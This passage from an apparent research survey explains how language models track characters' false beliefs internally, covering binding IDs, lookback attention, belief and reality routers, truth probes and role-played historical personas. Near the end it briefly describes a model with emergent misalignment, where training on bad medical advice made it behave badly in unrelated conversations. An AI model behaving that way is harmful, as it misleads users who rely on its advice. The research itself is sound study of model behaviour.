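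When the model reads "Remove the jar from Box 2", it attaches a tag to "jar" that makes it less likely to name a jar in any later answer. The tag does not specify the box. The standard test never exposes this shortcut, because each object appears in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote stories in which the shortcut should fail and measured how often the model wrongly left out the object.

| Story | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
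|---|---|---|
| Someone is told to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and someone removes one of them | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach and puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the tag brought the object back in 59% to 74% of failures in the first two kinds of story. The second kind resembles the risk of shared pointers, where updating Carol's belief also changes Anna's.

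Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested models on texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and someone then swaps the contents. The models left the original bindings unchanged. When asked about Box R, they replaced its tag with Box S's and used the new tag to find "sock" where it first appeared. In one version of Gemma, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to reach 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

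Both studies found that models leave the old information in place and work out the current situation when asked. This helps with false beliefs, since a model that overwrote the cup's old colour could not correctly answer what Anna still thinks. But both colours are then available when the model answers, so it must select the right one to answer correctly.

### How binding develops in training

Language models develop binding IDs without being programmed to. To find out what makes these IDs appear, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch. In the binding task, a network read sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" and had to produce "tall". Li and Webb then swapped the binding IDs and measured the flip rate, which is how often the answer changed to the other attribute.

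The variety of the training data mattered most. When any word could serve as a name or an attribute, the flip rate was 100%. When every word always had the same role, it fell to 44%. With a vocabulary of only five words, it was 23%. The network's design mattered much less, and even a simple network without attention reached 100%. This supports Smolensky's critics, who expected networks to learn such structure by themselves, although the networks need suitable data to do so.

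In a related pattern-completion task, networks with restricted training data answered new examples correctly even though their flip rate was close to zero. They had learned which words usually fill which role. When Li and Webb reversed the roles, the networks with small vocabularies failed. A network can therefore score well on familiar material without any real binding. Further training sometimes produced the binding mechanism long after the network had begun to answer correctly.

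Ordinary English resembles the restricted condition in that "Ann" is nearly always a person and "blue" nearly always a colour. Large models develop binding IDs anyway, perhaps because their training data vary so much in other ways. When Ravulapalli and Chadha trained small models directly on their recall task, learning to bind twice as many pairs took about four to six times as many training steps, counting only the runs that succeeded.

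### From lists to ordinary text

Most of these experiments use lists in which every name is different, each fact appears once and all the sentences have the same form. Gur-Arieh and colleagues varied the wording and found that this did not change the mixture of mechanisms. They also inserted filler such as "this is a known fact" between the items. A little filler did not change the mixture, but as they added more, the lexical mechanism weakened and information about order became less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, that information had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first item. This might help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

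The grid of people and relations has had less testing on ordinary text. Dai and colleagues used machine-written stories. In a collection of real documents, they could identify the grid where the text resembled their training examples. They also leave open what determines which people get an index, and what happens when someone's role changes. Both problems are common in ordinary text. A novel may call the same woman "Ann", "she" and "the doctor", and mention her in a hundred places, so her place in a list is not well defined.

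Researchers need access to a model's activations to study how it works inside, so nearly all of this work is on open models with at most 72 billion parameters. The strongest current systems may use a different mixture of strategies. Tang and colleagues suspect that their texts discouraged the models from keeping running records, because every instruction names the object it affects. A story that says only that Ben "tidied up" might require a different strategy.

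The lists contain only facts that the model can treat as true, so they don't test whether it can bind a claim to someone without also treating the claim as true.

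## How language models keep a character's belief apart from reality

A model that has recorded both the cup's actual colour and the colour Anna believes it is still has to select the right one for each question. Researchers first used probes to look for both points of view inside a model, and later used causal interventions to trace how the model selects one.

### Probes for two points of view

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave Mistral-7B short stories, each followed by a statement. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The statement is either "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" or "The milk pitcher contains oat milk". They trained probes on the activations of each attention head to predict whether the statement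 was true and whether Noor would think it was true.

Many heads carried enough information to predict whether a statement was true. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether Noor would agree with it, although a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. The design of the stories explains part of this gap. The pitcher contains almond milk in both versions, so a probe for the truth only has to detect whether the statement matches the latest change. Noor, however, agrees with "almond" if she saw the swap and with "oat" if she did not. A linear probe can't compute her view from separate information about which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. It succeeds only where the model has already combined the two, which makes the small group of heads the more interesting result.

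Zhu and colleagues then steered the model by pushing its activations towards the pattern for false statements that Noor believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true-belief questions fell from 95% to 85%. It answered both questions correctly for 58% of stories, up from 31%. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, false-belief accuracy rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both answers correct hardly changed (37% to 38%). The steering seems mainly to have made DeepSeek-7B give the false-belief answer more often, whether or not the character had seen the change.

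Zhu and colleagues need more support for treating the all-knowing view of the story as the model's own belief. A model can represent that the pitcher contains almond milk in the story without believing that Noor or her pitcher exists. In a story where Paris is the capital of Germany, the all-knowing view includes that fact, but a model that represents it may still answer "France" when the user asks about the real Paris. The researchers also trained the probes on labels they had supplied, so the probes would find a representation of the story's facts even if the model gave those facts no special status.

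### Looking back at the story

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced step by step how a model finds a character's belief. They worked mainly with Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. They describe a recurring operation called a lookback. The model stores content at one position in the text, together with an address, and puts a copy of the address, called the pointer, at a later position. When the model needs the content, attention matches the pointer to the address and copies the content to the later position.

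Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. The user asks, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" The model gives each name, container and drink an ordering ID that marks whether it came first or second.

| Layers | What the activations contain |
|---|---|
| 20–34 | Carla and the cup carry the ID "second" at their own positions |
| 33–38 | The position of "coffee" holds the IDs of Carla and the cup, along with its own ID, "second drink" |
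| By 34 | The last position of the prompt holds copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup |
| 34–52 | The last position holds "second drink" |
| After 56 | The last position holds "coffee" |

Two lookbacks connect these steps. In the binding lookback, the model uses the IDs of Carla and the cup to find "second drink". In the answer lookback, between layers 52 and 56, it uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee".

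The best evidence for the intermediate step comes from copying activations from one story into another, which can produce an answer that is correct for neither. The researchers wrote another story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, so the correct answer is "tea". They copied the activations at the last position from this story into the model's run on the original. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because the activations already contained the word. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". These activations evidently encoded "the first drink", which in the original story is Bob's beer. The model would have answered "tea" if they had encoded that word, or "coffee" if they had encoded Carla's identity.

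Another swap tested the binding lookback. The researchers replaced the activations for "beer" and "coffee" with those from a version that had the two sentences in the opposite order. This kept the drinks the same but exchanged their ordering IDs. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model answer "beer" to the question about Carla. It had attributed the contents of Bob's jar to Carla's cup, even though both drinks were still available in the activations.

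So far, neither character knows what the other did, so the correct answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the answer becomes "coffee". Prakash and colleagues found that the model handles this with a further lookback. They copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he cannot. Copying at the sentence about who can see whom changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, while copying at the question changed it only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked alone, but making both at once did. This is expected of a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. With just two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what the lookback retrieves, but it may be the ordering ID of the character whom Bob observes.

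Each container in these stories only ever holds one drink, so a character can be ignorant but not mistaken. The model never has to choose between a belief and a conflicting fact about the same object. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also appears in the dataset that contains Noor's story, where such conflicts occur, but their most detailed evidence comes from the simpler stories. They also analysed only stories where the model had answered correctly.

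### The value slot and the routers

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave a model texts in which a character's belief conflicts with reality, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red". The two sentences appeared in random order. The model then had to complete "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is".

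Steele and colleagues looked for the smallest part of the activations at the colour word that would control the model's answer. Their method learns a few directions in the activations, chosen so that copying only the components along them from a text with another colour changes the answer to that colour. They trained one set of directions on answers about Anna's belief and then tested it on answers about reality. In Qwen2.5 14B, copying these components had 95% as much effect on answers about reality as on answers about her belief. The figures for Mistral 7B and OLMo-2 7B were 89% and 87%, and the result also held when the texts described materials instead of colours. The same part of the activations therefore carries the value for both belief and reality, and the researchers call it the value slot.

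A belief can reach the slot because the text states it or because the model derives it from what someone saw, as in "Anna paints the cup blue. Ben paints the cup red. Carol sees Anna but not Ben." When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, the derived belief changed in about 99% of cases. When the text stated the belief outright, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in at least 95% of cases. Yet directions trained on either kind of belief also controlled the other, with 74% to 97% of their full effect in the models without instruction training. This extends the lookback account to stated beliefs, which need no inference from what the character saw.

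The slot does not settle whether "blue" is a belief or a fact, but Steele and colleagues found that activations at the end of the question do. They took part of the activations from a text about another object, such as one in which someone believes that a bowl is green, and inserted it at the end of "The cup is". The model's answer changed from "red" to "blue". Since it did not answer "green", the inserted activations did not carry a colour, but made the model give the belief about the cup instead of the fact. A corresponding insertion from a text about reality had the opposite effect. Both insertions worked in every case, in all three families of models.

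The researchers call these parts of the activations "routers". The belief router and the reality router are largely separate. Using one in place of the other produced less than 30% of the effect, the limit the researchers had set before testing Mistral and OLMo. To check that the models use the routers in ordinary processing, the researchers removed each one without inserting anything.

| Model | Router removed | Question | Correct before | Correct after |
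|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | Belief | What Anna thinks | 96% | 0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Reality | What is the case | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Belief | What Anna thinks | 60% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reality | What is the case | 77% | 2% |

The answers moved towards the other colour in the text. Without the belief router, the models made egocentric errors, giving the cup's actual colour as Anna's belief. Without the reality router, they made altercentric errors, giving Anna's belief as fact. Removing the router for the other kind of question, or a random part of the activations, had little effect. A model can therefore have both colours available and still report the wrong one if its routing fails. Because the experiment forced this failure, it does not show how often routing fails on its own.

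When the prompt was just "The cup is", the models gave the actual colour 75% to 100% of the time. This makes sense because "The cup is" normally introduces a fact, and it means that a weak or missing belief signal should usually lead to egocentric errors. On Leslie's account, the mind puts a belief in quotation marks when it stores it, whereas these models make the decisive selection when they reach the question.

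The activations at the colour word still contain some trace of the distinction. From them, a probe on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct could classify perfectly whether the colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality, though it may have detected only the different wording of the two sentences. This information lies outside the part of the activations that controls the answer, and copying the value slot from one sentence to the other does not transfer the distinction.

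The router results have some weaknesses. In the Qwen models, inserting a belief signal into a question that was already about a belief sometimes disrupted the answer, perhaps because the inserted activations were slightly unnatural. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen models also met the researchers' accuracy requirements on only one of five samples of texts, although the 14-billion-parameter model met them on all five.

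### Paintings, hypotheticals and the past

Anna's belief is one of many contexts in which a cup can have a colour other than its actual one. The cup may also be green in a painting or have been brown yesterday. *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, a companion study by Steele, Wen and Han, tested whether models handle such contexts in the same way, as Fauconnier's theory of mental spaces would suggest.

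The researchers trained a router on one context, such as "If things were different, the cup would be white", and used it on others, including beliefs and the past. They scored the transfer on a scale from 0, the effect of a random part of the activations, to 1, the router's effect on its own context. For instance, if a random part changes 30% of the answers, the router changes 100% in its own context and 80% in another, the score is

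(0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71.

The average scores were 0.73 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.89 for Pythia 2.8B and 0.71 for Falcon3 3B. A router trained on the past also worked for the future, which was not in its training data. Beliefs were no more separate from hypotheticals than from other contexts. Routers trained on paintings transferred less well than the others.

This sharing is compatible with the separation between the belief router and the reality router if models have a common way of selecting non-actual contexts and a different way of selecting reality. Nobody has tested whether the routers for two non-actual contexts, such as a belief and a painting, can work independently. The transfer results also come from models with about 3 billion parameters, and in the belief study, a model of this size could not reliably keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact.

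Larger models gave similar results for combined contexts. "Alice used to believe the cup was blue" uses the same value slot as "Alice believes the cup is red", but a separate router. The same holds for a painting of a photograph and for a painting inside someone's belief. Beliefs about beliefs fit the pattern too, though the shared slot was found only in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and the separate router only in Qwen2.5 14B. The main exception was that models often confused what someone might believe with what that person does believe.

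Another experiment separated the answer a model gives from the value it reasons with. The text gave an object's colour and a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen2.5 3B, one part of the activations completely controlled the colour the model reported but had no effect on who received the object. Another part completely controlled who received the object and changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3, where the part that controlled the reported colour also changed the recipient 49% of the time. So even if an intervention changes the colour a model reports, the model may still reason from the old one.

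### Beliefs, photographs and Python variables

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested whether the machinery for false beliefs is specific to beliefs at all. They used three kinds of task with the same structure:

- **Belief.** Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away. Bob moves the truck to Juniper Lane. Where would Alice go to find it?
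- **Photograph.** Someone photographs the truck on Elm Avenue before Bob moves it. Where does the photograph show it?
- **Code.** A Python program sets `b = a.copy()` and then changes an item in the list `a`. What does `b` contain?

In each case, something preserves the old state after the world has changed. Each task also had a version without this mismatch, in which Alice sees the move, the photographer arrives after it, or the program sets `b = a`, which makes `b` another name for the same list.

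For each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, the researchers took the head's output on one prompt, inserted it into the model's run on a matching prompt, and measured how far the answer shifted. The heads that mattered for whether there was a mismatch were concentrated in layers 29 to 35, while those that mattered for retrieving the right answer were in layers 36 to 46. When both the mismatch and the answer changed, each head's effect was close to the sum of its effects in the separate tests (a correlation of 0.98). This suggests that the two groups contribute separate steps to the answer. Gemma 2 27B showed a similar division.

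Much the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.87 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. The researchers also steered 22 of the heads with signals from each task. On belief questions, the photograph signal had 111% of the belief signal's effect, and the code signal had 75%. Transfer was weaker in other directions. The belief signal had 68% of the photograph signal's effect on photograph questions and 36% of the code signal's effect on code questions. This may be partly because the researchers had selected the 22 heads for their role in the belief task.

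These divergence heads, as the paper calls them, seem to work by redirecting attention. When Alice has missed the move, the later heads attend mainly to "Elm Avenue". When the researchers removed the mismatch signal just before those later heads, they attended more to "Juniper Lane". Adding the signal to a story in which Alice had seen the move had the opposite effect. The signal therefore resembles a pointer, but because there are only two locations, it could also be a simple bias towards the older one. In the code task, the researchers could vary the answer's position independently of the mismatch, and the divergence heads' outputs tracked whether there was a mismatch much better than they tracked position.

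Sahin and colleagues conclude that these models solve the task largely with general-purpose parts. They found no equivalent of the human brain region that seems to respond preferentially to thoughts, but that does not rule one out. Their method finds what the tasks have in common, so it could miss a belief-specific process, which might matter only in stories with no equivalent using photographs or Python variables, such as those about motives or deception.

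### When the facts come from training

In all these experiments the prompt states the facts, but a person's belief can also conflict with something the model learned in training. In an example from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, though it took place in New Jersey. The user asks either where the final is or where James thinks it is. Mechanist is a research system built from AI agents, and it formed the hypotheses and ran the experiments itself.

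In the small model Pythia 1B, the system identified separate attention heads for answering what a person believes and what is true. Disabling one head in layer 4 reduced accuracy on the person's belief from 86% to 34%, while accuracy on the facts remained at 71%. Disabling a group of later heads reduced accuracy on the facts from 78% to 21% and raised accuracy on the belief to 100%. The later heads apparently keep the belief in the prompt from overriding the fact the model has learned. During training, the model learned to report the belief before it learned to hold on to the fact.

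Wang and colleagues did not test photographs or code, so the separate heads for beliefs may not be evidence against the general-purpose account. The head in layer 4 might serve any claim the prompt attributes to a source. The two studies also used different tasks. Pythia only had to repeat James's stated belief, whereas the models given the food-truck stories had to work out whether Alice's belief was out of date.

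### How the accounts fit together

The findings can be combined into one account of the cup example. As the model reads, it uses ordering IDs to bind "blue" to Anna and the cup. It also records "red" for the cup, in the same kind of value slot. If the text describes what Anna saw instead of stating her belief, a visibility lookback and the divergence heads determine whether the change of colour applies to her. The question then activates a router, and attention retrieves one of the colours.

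Sahin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch signal determines whether the model should retrieve the old or the current value, and that a lookback then retrieves it. Steele and colleagues think their router may be close to the pointer in a lookback. They add that confirming this would require intervening on the attention queries and keys, which they have not done.

Sahin and colleagues found one signal that they could add or subtract to move the answer either way, whereas Steele and colleagues found two routers that point in nearly unrelated directions. The difference may come from what they compared. In the food-truck stories, the question is always about Alice, and the signal depends on whether she is up to date. In the cup texts, the belief is always false, and the router depends on whether the question is about Anna or the facts. A model could need both signals, because a question can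 be about Alice's belief even when she saw the truck move and her belief is up to date.

The accounts also differ in how much the pointer specifies. In the lookback account, it identifies a particular character and object. The mismatch signal only distinguishes an old value from a current one, which is enough when only one character is absent. But if Anna thinks the cup is blue, Ben thinks it is green, and it is actually red, both beliefs are out of date, so "use the old value" does not determine an answer. The model would also need information about whose belief to retrieve. The main experiments show how a model selects a belief over a fact, or one of two characters who know about different objects, but none includes a story that requires both. Different mechanisms may therefore be at fault when a model confuses Anna's belief with Ben's and when it confuses her belief with reality.

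All three groups worked with versions of Qwen2.5 14B, so a direct comparison should be possible. For example, one could remove the belief router and check whether the divergence heads still detect the mismatch and the lookback still finds the right character.

The simplicity of the texts limits these conclusions more than the number of models does. Sahin and colleagues used three story templates and one template for code, and Steele and colleagues filled a handful of templates with colours from a small set. In these texts, a character's view changes at most once. People in real stories also receive messages, doubt what they hear and change their minds. On the simpler texts, a model that has learned an abstract rule, such as "if the person left before the change, use the earlier place", might produce the same internal signals as one with a more flexible understanding of belief.

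### How easily the ability breaks

Many models track beliefs poorly even in simple stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open models with up to 32 billion parameters on 192 short passages. Only 14 of the models gave answers that depended reliably on whether a character had seen an object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size.

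The wording of the question also mattered. Both models and people were more likely to name the old location after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", possibly because speakers often say "John thinks" when they suspect that John is wrong. Some correct answers to false-belief questions may therefore come partly from the verb. Trott and colleagues found that the verb affected people about as much as it affected the average model, but what John had actually seen affected people much more than it affected any of the models.

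Steele and colleagues' results also suggest a threshold at around 7 billion parameters. The three 3-billion-parameter models they tested could not reliably work out a belief from what a character saw, while three 7-billion-parameter models could. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. But the threshold depends partly on the prompt. After four worked examples, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model could work out beliefs from what characters saw, though it still could not keep a belief apart from a conflicting fact. On beliefs about beliefs, Qwen2.5 7B scored 9% without instruction training and 94% with it, but the version without instruction training scored 100% when prompts led it through the reasoning. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt failed to elicit an ability the model has.

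Models that write out their reasoning before answering do better on some tests. de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini. All passed the classic false-belief task. The researchers also wrote new versions of the slightly altered tasks that GPT-3 had failed, such as one in which the character is told what is in a mislabelled box. The models passed most of these, and Claude did better with reasoning than without it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a box and labels it "Nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the label, but it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

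Nearly every model still failed on two kinds of alteration. In one, Adu puts a flower on top of a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Adu would presumably notice on returning that the flower was no longer on the chest. In the summary of its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. The model attributed a false belief to someone who could see that it was false, which is not an egocentric error. It apparently did so because the story resembled a familiar test. De Haan and colleagues offer another explanation, that the difference is obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. The test included two stories for each kind of alteration, so it can show that the weakness exists but not how common it is.

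More reasoning does not always help. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on three benchmarks. HiToM has beliefs nested up to four levels deep and characters who deceive one another, ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. In each pair below, only the second model reasons at length before it answers.

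| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o3 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.80 / 0.82 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Qwen3 32B without / with reasoning | 0.59 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.78 |

On HiToM, o3 scored 0.84 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.69 at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning breaks down on complex questions about beliefs, but a limit on output length may be a simpler explanation for some of this. Where they could, the researchers limited each output to 2,048 tokens, very roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM were concentrated at exactly that length, so the limit may have cut off some of its answers. That would also explain why Qwen3 8B improved from 0.48 to 0.71 when the researchers stopped its reasoning after 1,500 tokens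 and made it answer. They also found that some reasoning models did much better without multiple-choice options, which suggests that the models had been comparing the options with the story instead of working out the belief.

These tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that models in the GPT, Gemini and Claude families still confused facts with attributed beliefs. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) finds that newer models pass many standard tests but remain sensitive to small changes, and are significantly worse than people at following beliefs through a conversation.

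Models score lowest on stories that researchers selected for their difficulty. Sclar and colleagues, in *Explore Theory of Mind* (2025), used a program to vary who enters, leaves, speaks and moves objects, and searched for combinations that models get wrong. GPT-4o scored 9% on the resulting stories, and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0%. Such a search exaggerates how often models fail on ordinary stories, but it shows that the models' usual methods fail on many combinations of familiar events. Nobody has yet tested whether these failures occur in the divergence heads or the routers.

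## What counts as a model's own belief

Accusing a model of passing off Anna's belief as its own makes sense only if the model has beliefs of its own, or something close to them, and not just a record of what is true in the story. Such beliefs are hard to identify because a language model can speak as many different characters, which researchers call *personas*. The helpful assistant that answers by default is also a persona.

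### Four candidates

A model's belief about a question could be what its weights encode, what the text in its context stipulates, what its current persona would say, or what guides its behaviour whichever persona it adopts. These are usually the same, but they differ in the cases below.

| | A novel's narrator | A medieval physician | The default assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What is the capital of Australia? | What causes plague? | Who is the president? |
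| The weights encode | Canberra | A bacterium | The president at the time of training |
| The context stipulates | Perth | Nothing about causes | The newly elected president |
| The persona says | Sydney | Corrupted air | The newly elected president |
| What should guide behaviour across personas | Canberra | A bacterium | The newly elected president |

Suppose a user and a model are working on a novel in which Australia has moved its government to Perth, but the narrator, a sailor, thinks the capital is Sydney. If the user stops to ask where the real parliament is, the model should answer "Canberra".

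In the role play, the user asks the assistant to be a physician in 1348 and explain the plague. The user could then end the role play and describe their own fever and swollen glands. A model that recommended urgent medical care would not be relying on the physician's theory, but one that recommended bleeding would be applying it outside the role. The default assistant isn't playing a role, but it has read a news report of an election held after its training ended.

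Defining a model's own beliefs as whatever guides its behaviour across personas gives a sensible result in all three cases. A definition based only on the weights leaves out what a model can learn from its context and act on, as in the election case. One based only on the context may count fiction as belief, and one based on the persona can include claims that the model disregards as soon as the role ends. However, what guides behaviour across personas is the hardest of the four to measure, and a given model may have nothing stable enough to fit the description.

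### Four criteria for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) propose criteria for deciding whether something inside a model works like a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work for language models. For example, an economist can learn what someone believes by seeing which bets they accept, but a language model can't collect the winnings and may not want them.

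- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should give consistent answers when the wording changes, and it should cover combinations of statements. A model that believes "Paris is in France" should disbelieve "Paris is not in France".
- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the representation should work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
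- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it works out what to output.

Each criterion comes in degrees. Accuracy may seem the oddest criterion, since people have many false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. They also want beliefs to help explain why models perform well, and true beliefs do this better than merely reasonable ones.

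The criteria work best for showing that a claim supplied by the context is not the model's own belief. A novel's claims about Perth fail the accuracy criterion if the question is about the real Australia. The physician's views are harder to rule out. His medicine is wrong, but he is right that fire burns and that two and two make four, so a test made of easy questions would not distinguish his views from the model's. His theory of disease is also fairly coherent, and the model uses it to write his lines. A persona's opinions can therefore do well on coherence and use for as long as the persona lasts.

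Requiring beliefs to be stable over time would help exclude them. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss this requirement but decline to make it a fifth criterion, partly because philosophers disagree about how a person's beliefs at one time should relate to their beliefs at another. They suggest that new information within a conversation should not generally cause a model to drop some of its beliefs. For the physician, stability matters more than any of the four criteria, because the question is whether his theory persists after the game ends.

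### Truth probes and Alice's opinion

Researchers look for beliefs inside a model by training truth probes on true and false statements. The usual probe learns a direction *w* in the activations and an offset *b*, and gives a statement with activation *a* the score *w*·*a* + *b*. It classifies the statement as true if the score is positive.

Researchers can only train such a probe on statements whose truth is settled. Most of these are also easy to verify online and widely believed, so the probe may learn one of those properties instead. Herrmann and Levinstein found that a well-known truth probe fails on negation. When they negated statements of common facts, its accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

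Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. It gives the model each question with the answer "yes" and again with the answer "no", then looks for a probe whose outputs *p*(yes) and *p*(no) minimise

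[*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min[*p*(yes), *p*(no)]².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe is confident.

Farquhar and colleagues found the weakness in this method in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). They gave models film reviews and inserted a sentence stating whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive. Her opinion was chosen at random, regardless of the review. Suppose a review is negative, Alice calls it positive, and the question is "Is this review positive?" A probe for the truth outputs *p*(yes) = 0 and *p*(no) = 1, while a probe for Alice's opinion outputs the reverse. Both have a loss of 0, so the method does not favor the truth, and in these experiments it mostly found Alice's opinion. A probe trained on correct labels still found the sentiment of the review.

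Farquhar and colleagues also proved that properties unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the method's requirements. They expected later unsupervised methods to have the same difficulty distinguishing what a model knows from what a simulated character would say. The mistake here was the researchers', since the model may have correctly recorded that the opinion was Alice's.

Later work with labelled statements fixed some of these problems. In *Truth is Universal* (2024), Bürger and colleagues explained why probes fail on negation. They found that a statement's activation is roughly

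*a* = *m* + *t* × *g* + *t* × *n* × *s*,

where *m* is an average for the topic, *t* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *n* is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector *g* is a general truth direction, and *s* is a direction that reverses under negation. Among affirmative statements, truth therefore lies along *g* + *s*, and among negated ones along *g* − *s*. The overlap between the two is

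(*g* + *s*)·(*g* − *s*) = |*g*|² − |*s*|².

If *g* and *s* are about the same length, this is close to zero, and a probe trained only on affirmative statements does no better than chance on negated ones. Training on both kinds of statement can isolate *g*.

Marks and Tegmark also found in *The Geometry of Truth* (2024) that changing activations along such a direction can make a model treat a false statement as true, which is evidence that the model uses the direction. Friedman and Duede accept that the later work overcomes much of the trouble with negation, but report continuing doubts about whether models use what probes find. A probe might also find a property that coincides with truth, such as being widely believed by experts. To rule that out, researchers need statements where the truth differs from somebody's opinion.

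### Playing Darwin

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, built a test around that kind of contrast. They had models play 15 personas from the past, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. For each persona, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false but which the person would probably have accepted, and 120 "era-false" statements on matching topics, which people already knew to be false at the time. One of Darwin's era-believed statements is "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". Both sets are false, so any difference between them that appears when the model plays Darwin should come from Darwin's opinions.

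The researchers worked mainly with Llama 3.3 70B and induced the personas in four ways:

- a system prompt describing the character, which the model receives before the conversation
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name
- fine-tuning (further training) on 300 answers in the character's voice
- character training, a longer procedure in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and from descriptions of itself as that character.

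The system prompt made the model identify itself as the character every time, and fine-tuning did so 98% of the time. The biographical questions did so only half the time, though much more often for famous people.

Truth probes showed a small, selective effect. With every method, scores for era-believed statements held up better than scores for era-false ones. With the system prompt, for example, scores at one layer fell by 0.91 for era-believed statements, 1.88 for era-false ones and 1.61 for true ones. Since the era-believed scores also fell, the probe did not come to rate Darwin's mistakes as true.

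Some of this effect has little to do with the particular person. Thirty-two biographical facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88 between the two kinds of statement. The same number of facts about the other characters produced a difference of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced one of about a third of a point. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive difference.

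Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the models would maintain their claims. They wrote an era-believed claim into the model's own reply and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For comparison, they included a model with *emergent misalignment*, which means that training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, here bad medical advice, made it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The table gives the results for Llama, with the shift measured on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 is the average true one.

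| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's voice | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The first two rows cover claims that people believed in a particular era. In the last row, the shift is for falsehoods about historical atrocities, while the percentages cover 13 kinds of false statement. The researchers also calculated the shifts in somewhat different ways, so their order matters more than their exact sizes.

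The fine-tuned models mostly backed down, often while staying in character. They defended true statements from the period 65% of the time and era-false ones only 0.5% of the time, so they were not simply backing down from everything out of politeness. They defended Darwin's mistakes more often than other falsehoods, but much less often than facts.

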